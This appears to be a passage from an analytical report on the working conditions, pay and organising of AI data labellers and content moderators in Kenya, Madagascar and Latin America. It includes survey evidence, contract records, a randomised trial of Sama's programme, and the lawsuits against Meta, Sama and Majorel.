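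A moderator and a manager who took part in the project gave different accounts of a nine-hour day. The moderator described breaks of no more than five minutes, too short for a proper meal. The manager's breaks added up to an hour, but he had to make his team meet a quota of 50 tasks a day.

Pidoux and colleagues describe poor conditions as consistent across companies and countries. The survey can't support the claim about countries, because 94% of respondents who gave a location were in Kenya. It also depends heavily on people who had worked for Sama.

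The way the researchers found respondents probably increased the number of complaints. The union distributed the questionnaire, and 83% of respondents were unemployed when they answered. People who had lost their jobs might remember the work more bitterly than those who stayed. The list of problems also came from discussions with union members about what had gone wrong. But a survey run by the employer would have the opposite bias, since people who fear reprisals are unlikely to tell their managers about problems at work. The results are good evidence that these problems occurred at Sama and Majorel, but they can't show what share of current staff face them.

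### Requesting employment records under European law

Interviews and surveys rely on what workers remember and are willing to say. For a second study, *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), former employees asked the companies for records. They used the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation normally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex.

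Five workers took part. Three in Kenya wrote to Teleperformance, a Paris-based company that had taken over Majorel, and two in Nigeria wrote to Sama, which has an office in the Netherlands. Both Sama workers had contracts with the company's Kenyan subsidiary. Each worker listed the data they believed the company had collected, asked whether it held any, and then requested specific records. When a company refused or left something out, the worker sent up to three more requests.

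Both companies initially replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR. They released some records after the workers pointed to the companies' European operations. The GDPR covers data processed outside Europe as part of the activities of a company's European office. The researchers read it more broadly, as covering any organisation that moves personal data into or out of the EU. No court or regulator ruled on these requests, so the result shows that such requests can work, but not that the companies had to comply.

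Getting the records took from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance made the workers use an online form, and once sent a broken link to a new one. It offered payslips through a website, but two of the three workers no longer had their passwords and the third couldn't download the files. One worker eventually received a contract, another received an appointment letter, and the third received neither. Sama sent much fuller files, though one worker's lacked payslips, a performance rating and a page of the confidentiality agreement. Sama sent that page after a second request.

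Teleperformance also said it deleted appraisals, attendance records and similar data 12 or 20 months after deactivating a former employee's account. A worker who wants to prove unpaid overtime therefore needs to request these records soon after leaving, or preferably before.

### The terms in the contracts

Job titles and descriptions in the records often obscured the work. Teleperformance hired one person as a "Swahili customer service representative", but the job was moderating content and training new staff. The worker said the company had described it as translation. One Sama worker received a description of duties that included helping "our community" and reviewing reports of abuse, without using the term "content moderation" or warning about disturbing material. The description also called for knowledge of local politics and society, which supports the union's argument that the job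 requires expertise.

The contracts set a working week of 45 to 48 hours at Teleperformance and 45 at Sama. Supervisors assigned shifts and could ask for more hours, and both companies could move people to another site. Workers said that when a team was short-staffed, they had to stay until they had cleared every task, sometimes after public transport had stopped.

One Sama worker's contract was renewed twice for a year each time, then for a week, and then for three months. At Teleperformance, one contract was for three months and the other was for a year, starting with six months of probation.

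The two Sama workers each earned 40,000 Kenyan shillings a month plus an allowance of 20,000, about $465 in total at 2025 exchange rates. Teleperformance paid 30,000 and 36,000 shillings, or roughly $230 and $280. Bonuses could add up to 20% of monthly salary, but the contracts didn't state the targets workers had to meet. In one annual review, Sama gave a worker a performance rating of zero and a raise of 1,400 shillings.

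Sama's confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, and lasted for five years after a worker left. The company could seek money from former workers and ask a court to order them to stop speaking. The terms were broad enough to deter people from discussing their hours or targets, even with a union, though a technology company has legitimate reasons to keep users' posts and unreleased products secret. Workers had signed the agreements without receiving a copy, so they couldn't easily check what they had promised.

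These documents confirm some of the survey's findings, such as insecure renewals and strict secrecy, without relying on anyone's memory. They can't confirm how stressful the work was or how often people worked late. Five people who had already criticised their employers in public also don't represent all staff, although the companies probably used similar contracts for others in the same jobs.

Some of Sama's terms changed under outside pressure. Fairwork, an Oxford-based research project that rates employers, first found that Sama met none of its standards on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. According to Tighanimine and colleagues, the company then made 24 policy changes and committed to contracts that lasted one year by default or matched the length of a project. Its score rose to 5 out of 10 in 2023 but fell to 3 in the next assessment. Much of the public evidence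 about Majorel comes from former staff, some of whom are now suing the company, Sama and Meta.

### French start-ups and Madagascar

The most detailed research on French-speaking Africa comes from the group behind the Latin American platform surveys, which includes Clément Le Ludec, Maxime Cornet, Antonio Casilli and Paola Tubaro. They began in Paris in 2021 by interviewing 30 people at 22 AI companies, and learned that most of the data work went to contractors in Madagascar, a former French colony. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) reports 147 interviews with workers and managers at ten Malagasy companies, and 296 questionnaires. Its sample is much broader than that of the Kenyan survey, which mostly covered two employers.

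Home internet access is very expensive in Madagascar, so few people can work on platforms like Microworkers. Small companies provide the computers and connection instead, often in crowded suburban offices in Antananarivo, the capital. Many of these companies already ran call centres or did data entry for French clients. Nine in ten data workers were under 35, three quarters had some higher education and just over two thirds were men.

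*The problem with annotation* (Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, 2023) follows two products from the French customer to the Malagasy worker. One was a canteen checkout that recognises the food on a tray. The Paris start-up that designed it wrote a labelling guide, and team leaders at a contractor with about 100 staff taught the guide to the annotators. Annotators took difficult images to their team leader, who could ask the start-up about them on Slack. The start-up then revised the guide. When diners left their phones on their trays, the start-up asked the annotators to mark the phones so that it could blur them.

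The start-up had rejected Amazon Mechanical Turk because of poor quality. It wanted annotators who would learn its products, and its chief executive described them as "almost-employees, even if they're not technically employees". Unlike the workers at the rural centre Anwar and Graham studied, these annotators knew what they were helping to build and could suggest changes. But the start-up decided which suggestions to accept, and it paid the annotators through a contractor. Annotation made up only 1% to 5% of the cost of an AI project. Doubling what the start-up paid for it would have raised the total cost by at most 5%, so higher wages would probably have added little to the price.

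The other product was a camera system that supposedly detected shoplifting automatically. Annotators in Madagascar watched clips of six to eight seconds from European shops, almost live, and had under a minute to decide whether they showed a theft. If they chose "theft" or "suspicious", staff in the shop received an alert. The annotators were in effect remote security guards, and their shifts covered nights and weekends. Le Ludec and colleagues suspected that the software only detected that a person was in the picture.

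The researchers call this AI impersonation, where people do a job that customers believe software does. Shoppers in France also had little chance of knowing that people in Antananarivo were watching. The workers labelled stored clips as well, which the start-up could use to train a real detector, so the arrangement may have been temporary. Interviews for the study ended in January 2022, and software may now do more of the work.

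### Pay and promotion in Antananarivo

Most workers earned between €96 and €126 a month, according to the researchers' summary in The Conversation, *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*. Casilli and colleagues found that about half of this was a performance bonus, so a worker might be sure of only €48 to €63. Bonuses in the Kenyan contracts were much smaller relative to pay.

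The group's publications also differ on pay and contracts. The summary in The Conversation says supervisors earned eight to ten times as much as ordinary workers, but in the study of the two start-ups a manager earned about four times as much as an annotator ($200 compared with $50). The summary also describes most workers in formal companies as permanent staff, while Tubaro and colleagues write that contracts were often short because foreign demand fluctuated, and that companies often paid late. Conditions may have varied between the ten companies, and a table of contract types at each would show whether contracts did.

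Promotion was difficult even for permanent staff. Workers could move from labelling to moderation, but French clients kept control of the higher positions or gave them to more experienced contractors in French-speaking North Africa, according to *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025). Of 48 digital services companies in Madagascar's tax-free zones, French people owned 26 and Malagasy people owned nine. Many of the youngest workers still lived with their parents, whose support in effect subsidised the low wages.

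Informal businesses operated below the formal companies and paid less. A worker with a good reputation on an international platform would accept more tasks than one person could do and share them with relatives and friends, in a living room or a cybercafé. When formal companies were short of staff, they also passed work to informal businesses. Questionnaires that reach people through registered employers will miss most of this informal work.

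Tubaro and colleagues conclude that data workers are disadvantaged mainly because they are outside the companies that profit from AI, whether or not they have an employment contract. Malagasy workers had steadier pay and more contact with colleagues than Venezuelans on platforms, but little more claim on the client's profits. The comparison can't isolate the effect of working for a firm, because the countries also differ in language, internet access and economic conditions. A stronger test would compare people in Antananarivo who do the same task for the same client, some as employees and some through a platform.

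Madagascar may not be typical of French-speaking Africa, and the researchers did only a few interviews in Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire and Cameroon. In Egypt, they spoke to managers at three firms with clients in China and the Gulf as well as Europe. One owner said that staff in a Cairo suburb checked images from Chinese face-recognition cameras, but the researchers couldn't establish whether people were doing the software's work there too.

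### Outsourcing firms in Latin America

Much less is known about data workers employed by outsourcing firms in Latin America. Tubaro and colleagues mention such firms in countries like Argentina, but their Latin American evidence comes from two platforms. GIZ names Latin America as one of the main regions for data work, but its consultations covered only sub-Saharan Africa and Asia.

The main exception is *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020), which studies how people label images at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and the other in Bulgaria. It found that clients and managers largely decided how to interpret an image, much as clients did on the Venezuelan platforms. Earlier research had often blamed biased labels on annotators' personal views. Miceli and Posada's study of the Venezuelan platforms also included an Argentine outsourcing firm.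 Both studies focus on who decides what the data means, so neither offers figures on contracts, hours and pay comparable with those from Kenya.

Research on these workers is lacking, but there may be many of them. Eleven of the 17 firms on Pidoux and colleagues' map have offices outside Africa, mostly in the Americas, and Teleperformance is a large employer in Colombia. Its staff in Bogotá could answer the questionnaire the union used in Nairobi, which would show whether the company offers different terms in different countries.

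## Exploitation, opportunity or unrecognised skill: three accounts of data work

Few researchers dispute that data workers in Nairobi or Caracas have insecure jobs and earn little by American standards, but views differ on how to judge those jobs. Critics see rich companies profiting from people who can't afford to refuse. Outsourcing firms and many governments see paid work for people who would otherwise struggle to find any. Many organised data workers want to keep the work but think employers underrate the skill it takes.

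### Digital colonialism

The critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies need people to label data and check outputs, and can buy this work almost anywhere with an internet connection.
2. They buy much of it where people have few alternatives and will accept low pay.
3. Most of the value the work creates therefore goes to companies and investors in rich countries.
4. Rich countries took labour and raw materials from many of the same places in the past, so this continues a colonial relationship.

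Critics have several names for that relationship. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) reviews theories of "digital colonialism", which hold that American technology companies make people in the Global South dependent on tools the companies own. One theorist, Michael Kwet, looks at how the companies get their products into classrooms, which also ties local developers to their software. Tubaro and colleagues use Couldry and Mejias's term "data colonialism", which treats the extraction of data and labour as a continuation of historical colonialism. *Beyond Mechanical Turk*, a study of Brazilians on the platforms Appen and Lionbridge, uses the term "AI colonialism". Pidoux and colleagues prefer "digital apartheid", because African moderators mostly moderate posts for English-speaking markets while platforms spend little on moderation in African languages.

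There is good evidence that data workers have few alternatives. Casilli and colleagues conclude that technology companies draw on the "relative deprivation" of Venezuela as a whole and of a disadvantaged group in Brazil. Managers at the outsourcing firm Sama told Muldoon and colleagues that the firm had about 40,000 job applicants at any time. Another 1,000 people who had already worked for Sama were "on the bench", waiting without pay for a new project. With so many people available, Sama can easily replace a worker who asks for more money.

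It is harder to show who gets the value. Muldoon and colleagues report that Sama raised almost $85 million from investors, and that its directors in North America earn an estimated $300,000 a year, about 125 times an annotator's salary. But Sama can raise investment without making a profit, and the researchers use industry averages, not Sama's accounts, to infer the returns its investors expect. If Sama makes little profit, the main beneficiaries may be its clients, who get their data labelled cheaply.

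The colonial comparison fits some cases better than others. Tubaro and colleagues found that most Latin American data work goes to the United States and Europe, as older trade did, but that some Venezuelan work goes to Russia. A Venezuelan who works for a Russian client on bad terms may be just as exploited, so the fourth step of the argument could be wrong even if the first three are right.

### Seto's objection about Brazil

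Soares Seto rejects the description of Brazil as "a mere data colony", although he accepts that the country is subordinate in the world market. In the Institute of Network Cultures interview, he credits Brazil with strong researchers and companies. He also points out that the country temporarily blocked the social network X to make its owner, Elon Musk, obey Brazilian law, which a colony couldn't have done. Some of his comparisons are generous to Brazil. For example, he thinks it is better placed than Spain or Portugal, but both have access to large shared European supercomputers.

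Seto's objection concerns Brazil's position as a country, and he bases it mostly on Brazil's engineers, companies and state. A mother in Recife who sorts images on Microworkers gains little from the supercomputer owned by the oil company Petrobras, and Seto doesn't claim that she does. He draws on dependency theory, which attributes Latin America's poverty to its subordinate role in the world economy, and he argues that labour there is structurally overexploited. This is compatible with the critics' first three steps. He also says that Brazil is better off than almost every African country, so his objection gives little reason to drop the term "digital colonialism" for Kenya.

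### Impact sourcing

Leila Janah founded Sama on the idea of impact sourcing in 2008, as a non-profit called Samasource, because she thought a secure job at a living wage would help poor people more than expensive aid programmes. The company later became a for-profit business. An interview with Sama published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives its founding premise: talent is equally distributed, but opportunity is not. The full argument has three premises:

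1. Many poor young people could do digital work but can't get formal jobs.
2. Data work pays better than what they would otherwise do.
3. It teaches skills that lead to better jobs later.

The Rockefeller Foundation funded reports and conferences to promote the idea, and governments adopted a version of it. TechMoran's *Remotasks Shuts Down Operations in Kenya, Leaving Gig Workers Jobless* reports that President William Ruto met a student who earned money on Remotasks, a microtask platform, and praised him in a speech in Dubai in February 2024. Remotasks left Kenya the next month. Some development agencies have become more cautious. BMZ Digital.Global's *Behind the Algorithms*, on the German development ministry's website, stresses very low pay, surveillance and harm to moderators' mental health.

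Sama's figures support the first premise, at least for Nairobi. The company reported in early 2023 that 70% of the people it had hired there under this policy had lived on less than $1.90 a day, and 76% had been unemployed or underemployed. But managers in Gulu, a Ugandan city where Sama is one of the largest formal employers, told Muldoon and colleagues that they preferred graduates because graduates learned faster. One said the centre had hired nobody without a degree for the past year. Graduates can be poor too, but hiring only graduates excludes many of the people impact sourcing is meant to help.

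Sama also promised a living wage, which its staff calculated as 27,469 shillings a month (about $201) in Kenya in 2022. In 2023, one worker showed the researchers a payslip with base pay of 23,805 shillings. A senior manager said that all staff reached the living wage if benefits and bonuses were included. After the researchers presented their findings, Sama raised everyone's base pay to the living wage.

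### The randomised trial in Nairobi

*Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) provides the strongest evidence that these jobs are better than the alternatives. Working with Sama, the researchers randomly divided 1,115 applicants for a training course into three groups. The control group of 281 got nothing. Another 286 people took the course, ten days of basic digital skills and data labelling, but couldn't apply to work at Sama. The other 548 took the course and were referred for a job there, but still had to pass an interview. About half of this group ended up working at Sama.

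After two and a half years, people with a referral earned 37% more than the control group, or 4,973 shillings a month above the control group's average of 13,440. Their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower, and they had more savings and were more satisfied with their lives. The course alone had no clear effect on earnings, though after 16 months people who had only taken the course earned less than the control group by one measure. Atkin and colleagues suspect that the course raised their hopes of a technical job without giving them a way to get one.

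The 37% gain is an average over everyone with a referral, including the half who never worked at Sama. If the whole gain went to those who did work there, they gained about 10,000 shillings each, or 74%. The referred group also worked 22% more hours than the control group, so its average hourly earnings were only about 12% higher. Most of the gain therefore came from having more work rather than from better hourly pay.

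The trial also shows why before-and-after figures can mislead. According to Muldoon and colleagues, Sama says its workers' earnings rise 3.6 times on average when they join. In the trial, the control group's average earnings also rose about 3.6 times, from 3,686 to 13,440 shillings, without help from Sama. Most applicants were unemployed and in their early twenties, and many would have found some work anyway.

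Women with a referral earned 60% more than women in the control group, compared with 26% for men. This is partly because women in the control group earned less than the men, so the same raise was a larger percentage for them. These averages also don't measure how women were treated at work. Several workers told Muldoon and colleagues that male managers offered women jobs in exchange for sex, and that managers let pregnant women's contracts lapse to avoid paying for their leave. Sama later began a zero-tolerance campaign against sexual harassment.

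These results support the second premise of impact sourcing, but they don't refute the critics, because a deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair. Someone lost in a desert gains by paying $1,000 for a bottle of water, but the seller has still taken advantage of them. The trial tested how a job at Sama compares with what people would have had without it, while the critics are concerned with how what workers get compares with what their work is worth.

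### Evidence on later jobs and skills

The evidence that data work leads to better jobs is weaker. At the final survey, 37% of the people with a referral still worked at Sama, so much of their gain was their current salary. Atkin and colleagues also found that people who had left Sama earned considerably more than those who had never worked there, and suggest that the experience helped them earn more elsewhere. But there were only about 60 of these former employees. On a measure that gives less weight to very high earners, their advantage was small enough to be due to chance, so a few people who did very well may explain much of the difference. They weren't clearly less likely to be unemployed, either. Sama had also chosen whom to hire, so its former employees may have been stronger candidates to begin with.

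Some workers told Muldoon and colleagues that the annotation skills they had learned were useful only at other annotation firms, while many thought that the communication, presentation and office skills would help them elsewhere. Janah had written that people often stayed little more than a year, but by 2023 managers said many stayed for more than five years. Sama had not surveyed its former staff for some time, so it didn't know what had become of them. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, says in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) that ordinary companies don't value his experience.

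Trials of other kinds of work show that a first job can help, but doesn't always. In *Employment Exposure*, Godlonton (2018) studied young men in urban Malawi whose chances of getting a short-term job were set at random, and found that the work led to large gains in later earnings. In Ethiopia, Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2018) randomly offered young people either an industrial job or $300 and business training. After a year, those who got the money earned a third more than a control group, while the job offer produced no such gain. A similar trial could compare data-labelling jobs with cash grants of the same cost, and follow people for several years after they leave the work.

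### Honneth's "struggle for recognition"

Organised data workers often accept that the jobs are needed and that the pay is too low, but put more emphasis on skill. According to Pidoux and colleagues, these workers object to their working conditions, not to the work itself. They argue that data work takes knowledge and judgement, that employers treat it as unskilled, and that pay, safety and status should match what it requires. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* lists fair pay and transparent contracts among the aims of Kenya's two main data workers' organisations.

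Pidoux and colleagues interpret these demands using the German philosopher Axel Honneth's theory of recognition. Honneth argues that people need three kinds of recognition from others to have a healthy relationship with themselves. Love and friendship give them confidence, equal legal rights give them self-respect, and esteem for what they contribute, especially through work, gives them a sense of their own value. A moderator whose contract calls her a "customer service representative", for example, gets no esteem for the job she actually does. People who are denied recognition feel disrespected. If they discover that others have the same experience for the same reason, they may organise, which Honneth calls a struggle for recognition.

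There is reasonable evidence that the work takes skill. Moderators need local knowledge, and Tubaro and colleagues note that Latin American data workers must also work in English and keep foreign business hours. Managers in Gulu prefer to hire graduates, which suggests they recognise this skill, even if the pay doesn't reflect it. But the preference could simply mean that many unemployed graduates are available.

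Some of the unrecognised skills that Pidoux and colleagues list are less convincing, such as being available for long hours and having the resilience to cope with disturbing material. They compare these to abilities that employers have long treated as natural in women and therefore not worth paying for. But an employer who praised moderators for their resilience might feel less need to limit their exposure to violent videos. It would be safer to treat long hours and trauma as harms to reduce, and to base the claim for higher pay on language, judgement and local knowledge.

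Recognition alone may not raise pay, either. Wages depend partly on how many people can do a job, and Sama had 40,000 applicants. The philosopher Nancy Fraser has argued against Honneth that unfair distribution has economic causes that respect alone won't remove. Honneth replies that pay scales already reflect judgements about whose contribution counts. Both may be partly right about data work. A better job title could help a moderator get her next job, but a raise probably requires a union, a law or a client who insists on it.

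Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, combines parts of all three arguments in *Human Capital* (Kinyua, 2026). She complains that people treat data labelling as an entry-level job and not a "real" one, although it has existed for a decade. She agrees with the government that Kenya has many educated young people who speak good English and need jobs, but compares them to a cake that the president is giving away instead of selling. She also wants to know who her clients are and what they are building, and thinks she could give them useful feedback.

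### What $400 a month is worth

A Kenyan employee who works 45 hours a week for $400 a month earns $2.05 an hour. That salary is in the most common pay range in the African Content Moderators Union's survey. Whether it is good pay depends on what it is compared with.

The client's price is the hardest figure to find. Sama did not disclose the value of its contract with Meta even when the contract's end led to more than 1,000 job losses, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1000 jobs*. But *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling text. The table uses that price for all 195 hours.

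| Benchmark | Amount a month | $400 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum wage, as implied by Atkin and colleagues | About $120 | 3.3 times as much |
| Living wage in Kenya, as calculated by Sama for 2022 | $201 | Twice as much |
| Average earnings in Kenya, as cited by Pidoux and colleagues | $590 | 68% |
| Client's price at $12.50 an hour | About $2,440 | 16% |

The figures come from different years, so only the large differences mean much. $400 looks good compared with the legal minimum or Sama's living wage, and that comparison supports the case for impact sourcing. It looks low next to the national average, but that average probably covers only formal employees, and J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* reports that about 84% of Kenyan workers had informal jobs in 2018. The control group in the Nairobi trial, which included people with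 no work, earned about $130 a month.

The comparison with the client's price supports the critics, but the other 84% isn't all profit. Sama told *Time* that the $12.50 also paid for infrastructure, team leaders and quality analysts. Its accounts would show how much was left after those costs. Without them, the table shows that the worker gets a small share of the price, but not who gets the rest.

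None of these benchmarks fits the argument about skill very well. The right comparison would be with other Kenyan jobs that require similar education and judgement, such as translation or junior editing, but nobody seems to have made it.

The verdict also depends on hours and expenses. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) states that data workers earn barely more than the minimum wage, especially when unpaid work is counted. That can't be true of someone earning $400 a month where the monthly minimum is $120, because she would have to work about 650 hours a month to fall to the minimum hourly rate. The claim is more plausible for people on lower pay or in jobs with a higher legal minimum.

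Self-employed workers need to earn more than employees to live equally well, because they pay for their own electricity, internet and insurance. WageIndicator, a research organisation that compares wages, worked with the Data Labelers Association to survey 57 Kenyan data workers. Most earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, but when the researchers added these costs to a living wage, only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough. The sample is small, and the survey took place during mass layoffs.

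### What data workers write about their work

The Data Workers' Inquiry publishes reports, films and comics by data workers who investigated their own workplaces. DAIR's *Dataworkers Inquiry* page describes the project as an adaptation of Karl Marx's 1880 workers' inquiry. Its contributors include people in Kenya, Venezuela, Brazil and Syria, and Syrian refugees in Lebanon.

These workers write about AI mainly as something that hides the people who do the work, and say little about it as a distant or superhuman technology. Michael Geoffrey Asia, in Kenya, describes work in which users think they are talking to a machine while the human emotion in their conversations becomes data. Ruba, in Brazil, made an animated video, *Artificial AI made in Brazil*, that contrasts the promise of work without a boss with strict deadlines and unclear rules. Alexis Chávez reports that Amazon Mechanical Turk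 pays some workers in gift cards instead of money, which makes them more dependent on the company, especially in countries with unstable economies.

The contributors disagree about whether they would want the work at all. Roukaya al-Hammada called her report on Syrian refugees in Lebanon "If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks", but *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) treats losing the work as a serious harm. In December 2023, the payment company AirTM told Remotasks workers that it was investigating their earnings. It then froze their accounts and returned the money to Remotasks, which permanently closed the workers' accounts in March 2024. One worker, Chris, could no longer pay his rent, and another, Victor, couldn't pay his sick child's medical bills. The same workers had complained about unfair pay and about software that misjudged their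 work, and one said that rates depended on where a worker lived.

These views are compatible if people have few alternatives, since a refugee can dislike a job and still be worse off without it. But the views lead to different priorities. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a clinical psychologist and former moderator, has designed a mental health programme for data workers, which would make the existing work safer. Mophat Okinyi founded a non-profit that aims to build a strong African technology industry, which could give people a choice of other jobs.

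Some contributors object to the tasks themselves. James Oyange, a former TikTok moderator, writes about workers being asked to send pictures of their feet, and argues that companies now treat the human body as raw material. He told the journalist Isobel Cockerell that "innovation should not mean exploitation" (*In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, Cockerell, 2025). Better pay and a proper job title would not answer his objection to selling pictures of his body. Oyange is also one of the union members who wrote the study with Pidoux, so its claim that data workers contest only their conditions does not hold even for everyone who wrote it.

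## Unions, lawsuits and labour law

Employers have little reason to meet data workers' demands for better pay and recognition unless refusing would harm the business. A threat to leave is more effective when workers are hard to replace, and a strike is easier to organise among people who share an office. Workers also need someone to bargain with, normally a legal employer. Public attention can partly compensate when workers lack these advantages, because a well-known company may give in to avoid embarrassment.

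### Who has bargaining power

Seto writes that developers have considerable bargaining power because their skills are in high demand, even though they are often subordinate within large corporations. Suppose a developer who earns $3,000 a month asks for 10% more. The raise would cost the employer $3,600 a year, and if a replacement took three months to find and train, the delay could easily cost more. But developers hold this power individually, and someone who can get a raise by threatening to leave has less reason to join a union. Freelancers also have no shared workplace, and developers at an outsourcing vendor may want things that only the client can grant.

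The content moderators in Nairobi were in nearly the opposite position. Sama could easily replace most of them, but they shared a building, had an identifiable employer and moderated posts for one of the best-known companies in the world. Some were also harder to replace because few applicants can moderate posts in languages such as Tigrinya.

Microtask workers have the least power, because they have no shared workplace or legal employer and often don't know who the client is. Online groups partly replace a workplace, but few of the Brazilians Tubaro and colleagues surveyed took part in such groups.

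Even well-organised moderators can lose their jobs when a client leaves, a problem ordinary factory workers may not have. In April 2026 Meta ended its contract with Sama in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried to keep the work, failed, and issued redundancy notices. The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* quotes Sama's country lead, Annepeace Alwala, as saying that "client projects evolve", and reports her saying that Sama was supporting the affected staff. Even if all those employees had joined a union, it could have negotiated severance with Sama, but probably could not have negotiated with Meta over whether to stay. Much of the fight in Kenya has therefore been about whether Meta was also an employer.

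### The African Content Moderators Union

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moved to Nairobi in 2019 to moderate Facebook posts for Sama. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC), in *Meta & Sama lawsuit*, Sama dismissed him soon after he tried to form a union. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues, and accused him of putting its relationship with Meta at "great risk".

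Moderators in Nairobi formed a union in May 2023. BHRRC's *Kenya: Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta* reports that its founders were more than 150 people who moderated for Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported them. Richard Mathenge, one of the founders, had labelled data and led a team at Sama for two years. His film *Data Workers Organizing* (Mathenge, 2024) presents the union's demands, including living wages, transparent recruitment, training that leads to promotion, and industry-wide standards. He wanted the union to become an umbrella organisation for moderators and tech workers across Africa.

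Kenyan law requires an employer to recognise a union for bargaining only if it represents a simple majority of the employees eligible to join. The union is still far from that. Its founding group was about a seventh of the number of people Sama made redundant at one site in 2026, and many of its members no longer work in the industry. Former staff can sue, publish research and advise others, but they can't go on strike.

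The union's achievements are similarly limited. Its members helped map the outsourcing firms in Africa and obtain employment records under European law, but neither Mathenge nor BHRRC reports a collective agreement with any employer. The best-documented improvements at Sama, such as longer default contracts and a rise in base pay to the company's own living wage, followed pressure from Fairwork and visiting academics.

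### The Data Labelers Association

Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which began in Nairobi in early 2025, represents people who label data and train AI systems, including those who find work through platforms. An association suits them better than a union in one respect, because Kenya's labour relations law gives employees the right to join a union, and a person who labels images on a website may not legally be an employee.

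The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, also contributed to the Data Workers' Inquiry. He told the journalist Jason Koebler that he had spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job in which he posed as a sex chatbot. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress and eventually quit. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) lists the association's demands as better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements.

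The association held one of its largest events in a Nairobi park in February 2026, to sign up members and help them tell their stories. Many speakers didn't give their full names.

So far the association has won more attention than money. It has helped researchers survey its members' wages and joined a legal action in France against Teleperformance. Neither lets it raise the price of a task, because a platform can offer the same task to someone in another country. It could probably do more about payment disputes, such as the earnings Remotasks workers lost in 2024, because a lawyer or reporter can press one company over a known sum.

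### The cases against Meta, Sama and Majorel

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi's Employment and Labour Relations Court on 10 May 2022. According to BHRRC's summary, he wants compensation for current and former staff, protection for union rights, an independent human rights audit, and the same health care and pay scale for moderators as for Meta's own employees. His lawyers argue that Sama's advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and didn't warn applicants about disturbing material. They say this deception amounted to forced labour and, for people brought from other countries, human trafficking.

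A second group sued in March 2023, after Sama announced that it would close its moderation centre. The group had 43 people according to early reports, and between 183 and 187 according to later ones. The claimants allege that Sama and Meta staged the redundancies to punish them for organising, and that Meta told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. According to BHRRC, none of those who applied to Majorel got an interview. Many of the claimants were migrants who risked losing the right to stay in Kenya along with their jobs.

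Meta mainly argued that a Kenyan court couldn't hear the claims because the company had never employed the moderators and wasn't registered in Kenya. It lost this argument in the labour court in February and April 2023. MyJoyOnline reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the April ruling in September 2024. By then, 28 months had passed since Motaung's filing, and the courts had settled only that a trial could go ahead. Nothias, a researcher at New York University who summarised the cases in March 2026, writes that one winning argument was that Meta sells advertising to people in Kenya.

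The moderators won their biggest victory in interim orders of June 2023. According to Foxglove (2023), a British organisation that supports the claimants, Judge Byram Ongaya ordered Sama and Facebook to keep the moderators in their jobs and pay them until the full hearing. He also ordered psychological and medical care for them, barred the blacklist, and called the work "inherently hazardous". Nothias adds that the court held Meta to be the "true employer", partly because the moderators used Facebook's own software.

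Foxglove describes this as a finding that the mass dismissal was legally invalid. But an interim order only protects people while a case continues, and the judge who hears all the evidence can reach a different conclusion. The orders also didn't guarantee that anyone would be paid. In December 2023 another judge ruled that Meta's failure to pay dozens of moderators was not deliberate disobedience of the court (DW, *Kenya: Facebook parent Meta not in contempt*, 2023).

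The two sides had meanwhile tried mediation, with former chief justice Willy Mutunga as the proposed mediator, but the talks collapsed in October 2023. According to DW, the moderators rejected an offer as too low. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies had only been buying time. Both accounts could be true, since a low, late offer would look like a delaying tactic to people without wages.

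In February 2026 the court postponed its next rulings, which frustrated the claimants, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In April it refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition and ordered witnesses for Meta, Sama and the occupational safety authorities to face cross-examination. Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) names Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, as one of them. The moderators dispute her statements that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The dispute matters because a company's control over workers is evidence that it employs them.

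The court now handles the two petitions together. The table separates what the moderators allege from what judges have decided.

| Allegation | Companies' reply | Rulings so far |
|---|---|---|
| Meta was the real employer | Meta says it never employed the moderators | Interim ruling for the moderators; a trial can go ahead |
| Misleading job advertisements led to forced labour and trafficking | Sama calls Motaung's allegations inaccurate | No finding |
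| Sama dismissed Motaung for organising | Sama says he bullied and coerced colleagues | No finding |
| The 2023 redundancies were a sham | Sama and Meta say they were genuine | Interim ruling for the moderators |
| Majorel rejected former Sama staff on Meta's orders | Meta denies any part in hiring | Interim order against a blacklist |
| The companies failed to protect moderators' mental health | Meta says it takes its responsibilities to reviewers seriously | Interim order to provide care |

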